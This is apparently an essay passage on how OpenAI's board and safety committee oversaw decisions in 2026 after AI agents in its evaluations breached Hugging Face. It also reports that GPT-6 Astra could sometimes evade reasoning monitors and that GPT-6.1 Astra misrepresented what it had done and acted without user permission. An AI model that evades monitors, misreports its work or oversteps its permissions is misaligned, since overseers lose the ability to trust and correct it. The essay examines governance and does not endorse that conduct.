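
It is also unclear what "oversight" involved. The committee might have chosen the investigators' questions or only read their conclusions at the end. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI said it would go over the review with the committee once the work was complete, which is consistent with either possibility.

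McCauley complained that the chief executive knew things and didn't tell the board. In July, however, the warning doesn't seem to have reached even the managers in charge of the response, so they could not have passed it on, and an honest chief executive would not have solved the problem. Directors would have needed another way to hear from the team that saw the agents, or their own staff to look for gaps.

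OpenAI had programs that read models' written reasoning and flag bad behaviour, but it was not running them on the evaluations behind the attack. It later estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Without foreseeing any particular attack, a director could have found the gap in monitoring by asking which tests nobody monitored. The directors may have asked this, and either received a poor answer or accepted the risk.

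OpenAI's first account of the discovery also shows how a true report can mislead. In July, OpenAI said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is accurate, but OpenAI left out that the alert came three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The committee may have received a fuller account in private. By the end of August, its members could also read an investigation by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, so they no longer depended entirely on management's account.

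### Pauses, a release and a shelved model

Over the next two months OpenAI made several decisions that a safety committee is meant to check. The table shows who made them, as far as is publicly known. The committee may have approved or even demanded some of them without a public announcement.

| Decision in 2026 | Who made it | Safety committee's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting cybersecurity evaluations, July | OpenAI staff | None known |
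| Reviewing the attack, from July | OpenAI, with outside advisers | Oversaw the review |
| Pausing some work on Astra, 7 August | OpenAI | None known |
| Pausing some training for two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI, announced by Altman | None known |
| Restarting the largest training run, 28 August | OpenAI | None known |
| Releasing GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | OpenAI | None known |
| Halting some training again, September | OpenAI | None known |
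| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | OpenAI, explained by its head of safety systems | None known |

The August pauses began after internal tests of Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*. Eleven days later Altman announced a wider pause in reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. "We have paused some frontier RL training," he wrote, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). "We" could include the board, and chief executives often announce decisions that others made or forced.

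Some of these decisions belong with staff. Under rules OpenAI introduced after the attack, employees who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Part-time directors can't work at that speed and shouldn't try to, but they can decide who has the authority to stop a training run and whether managers need the committee's consent to restart it.

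Restarting is therefore a better test of the board than pausing, because a restart can usually wait a few days. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered evidence that the safeguards worked. OpenAI restarted the run two days later. The committee may have examined that evidence closely, or may have learned of the restart afterwards.

Releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September required an even larger judgement. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor and received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 tasks. It also reports that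 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and that the model could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. The overview describes this trade-off openly but doesn't mention whether the committee approved it.

OpenAI halted training of some of its most advanced models in September, as Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* mentions. It then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developers' conference. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes acted without asking the user's permission. Both Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, and Ray's (2026) *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* attribute the decision to OpenAI.

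Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain, in its first annual report on the mission, how it told the committee about these incidents and what the committee did about them. Answers that include dates would settle most of the uncertainty in the table.

### Executive dominance and rubber-stamping

The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is strong evidence that OpenAI's board was not a rubber stamp then. Most of the boards that researchers observed challenged their executives mildly if at all, but this one removed a famous and successful chief executive. It is harder to rule out that Altman dominated the board. McCauley said he resisted oversight, and he returned within days, while she and Toner left the board.

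Altman later lost some of his formal influence over safety. When OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its members included Altman, Bret Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, as Fortune (2024) reported, so an executive was helping to review the safety of his own company's work. That September the committee became an independent oversight body chaired by Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), and Altman left it.

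David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave the most critical testimony about the board's approval of large deals. He said the nonprofit gave up significant value in Microsoft's $10 billion investment of 2023, and again in the 2025 restructuring, without properly evaluating what it received in return. He also said a board should not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and wrongly says that none was needed. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had done this with GPT-4 Turbo.

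Schizer's evidence has limits. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinion on facts that the lawyers asked him to assume. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more. His answer is sound, because a nonprofit can be rich and still have accepted a bad price. But he did not show that the price was bad, and OpenAI says independent advisers helped the foundation's board with the 2025 terms.

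For 2026, Kolter's testimony about delays is the best evidence against rubber-stamping, but its strength depends on how many models the committee reviewed. Two requests for delay would suggest an active committee if it reviewed five models, but a rather compliant one if it reviewed 50.

The pauses don't show how much influence the committee had either. Altman and his managers may have decided everything and told the committee later, in which case it had little influence even though the decisions were cautious. Or they may have held models back because they expected the committee to refuse. Peppiatt's and Ostrower's surveys at least asked people what their boards did. In this case, outsiders mostly see the company's decisions, which could easily have been the same under a strong board or a weak one.

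### Too many decisions, and the work between them

OpenAI made at least six major decisions about safety between 7 August and 28 September 2026. Chait, Ryan and Taylor thought boards drift because important decisions are so rare, but OpenAI's part-time directors were more likely to have too much to decide than too little. That makes their apparent lack of staff more important.

Some evidence suggests that work was neglected in the quieter months before that. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to review it at least once a year and to update it before any model reaches a critical level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI designated Astra as critical without making that update, so the policy contained no safeguards written for such a model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun a rewrite by 18 August, but only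 after the attack.

Management is primarily responsible for this lapse, and someone may have reviewed the framework on time and decided that it could wait. But the committee's job is to oversee the company's safety processes, and an overdue policy is about the easiest thing for it to notice. The lapse resembles Ostrower's finding that boards of ordinary charities were least active in tasks with no enforced deadline.

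Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September, is unlikely to treat quiet periods as safe. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three, though he stresses that these are rough personal judgements. He wrote on joining that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took the problem. That is mildly reassuring, but he had not yet had much chance to see them at work.

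News reports disagreed about his position. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. The OpenAI Foundation, which is probably the more reliable source, says he is only a non-voting observer at the company. As an observer, he can presumably hear the company board's discussions without becoming responsible for its decisions, which is useful for someone who has to check them.

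### Enforcing a decision that staff and investors resist

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, and the review accepted that they were entitled to use it. The dismissal failed because they could not keep the company's staff without him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. If those employees had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company that had valuable software but very few people to develop it.

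McCauley testified that, after the dismissal, directors heard reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder, were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". This account is second-hand, and staff had their own reasons to object to the dismissal. The board had explained very little, and many employees hoped to sell shares in a planned deal that the crisis put at risk.

The letter is also a poor measure of how many employees thought the board was wrong. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. An employee in her position might prefer OpenAI without Altman to a job at Microsoft, but still sign if she expected most of her colleagues to leave, because staying without them would be worse than either. Her signature then makes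 others more likely to expect departures and sign too, so a board can lose the support of people who share its concerns.

The WilmerHale review criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. More preparation would probably have helped, because the directors could have had a permanent successor ready and an explanation that employees could judge for themselves. Instead, OpenAI went through two interim chief executives in less than a week. Most boards in Larcker and Meehan's survey also had no successor ready. But consulting Microsoft or the staff beforehand would have given Altman time to organise against the dismissal, and the directors already doubted that he was honest with them. It is hard to say whether a slower attempt would have succeeded or failed at an earlier stage.

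Altman still agreed to an investigation and stayed off the board until March 2024. He would hardly have accepted these terms if the directors had had no leverage.

Studies of nonprofit boards seldom measure whether a chief executive's dismissal lasts. Larcker and Meehan asked only whether a board had told a chief executive to leave in the past ten years. A researcher who compared OpenAI's chief executive at the end of 2022 with the one at the end of 2023 would have found the same man and might have classed the board as passive, although it had fired him in between. The closest parallel among the earlier cases is Kids Company, which depended on its founder's fundraising. At OpenAI, the threat came from employees and an investor, and the directors could not have replaced them by raising money.

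The problem is probably worse for larger decisions. Kolter said nobody had resisted the committee's requests for delays, but staff may accept a wait of a few weeks much more easily than the loss of their chief executive. Permanently refusing to release a model that had cost the company billions would be a harder test, especially if a competitor was about to release something similar. Directors who remember 2023 might decide not to try. Outsiders would then be unable to tell whether the board had agreed with its managers or had given way because it expected to lose.
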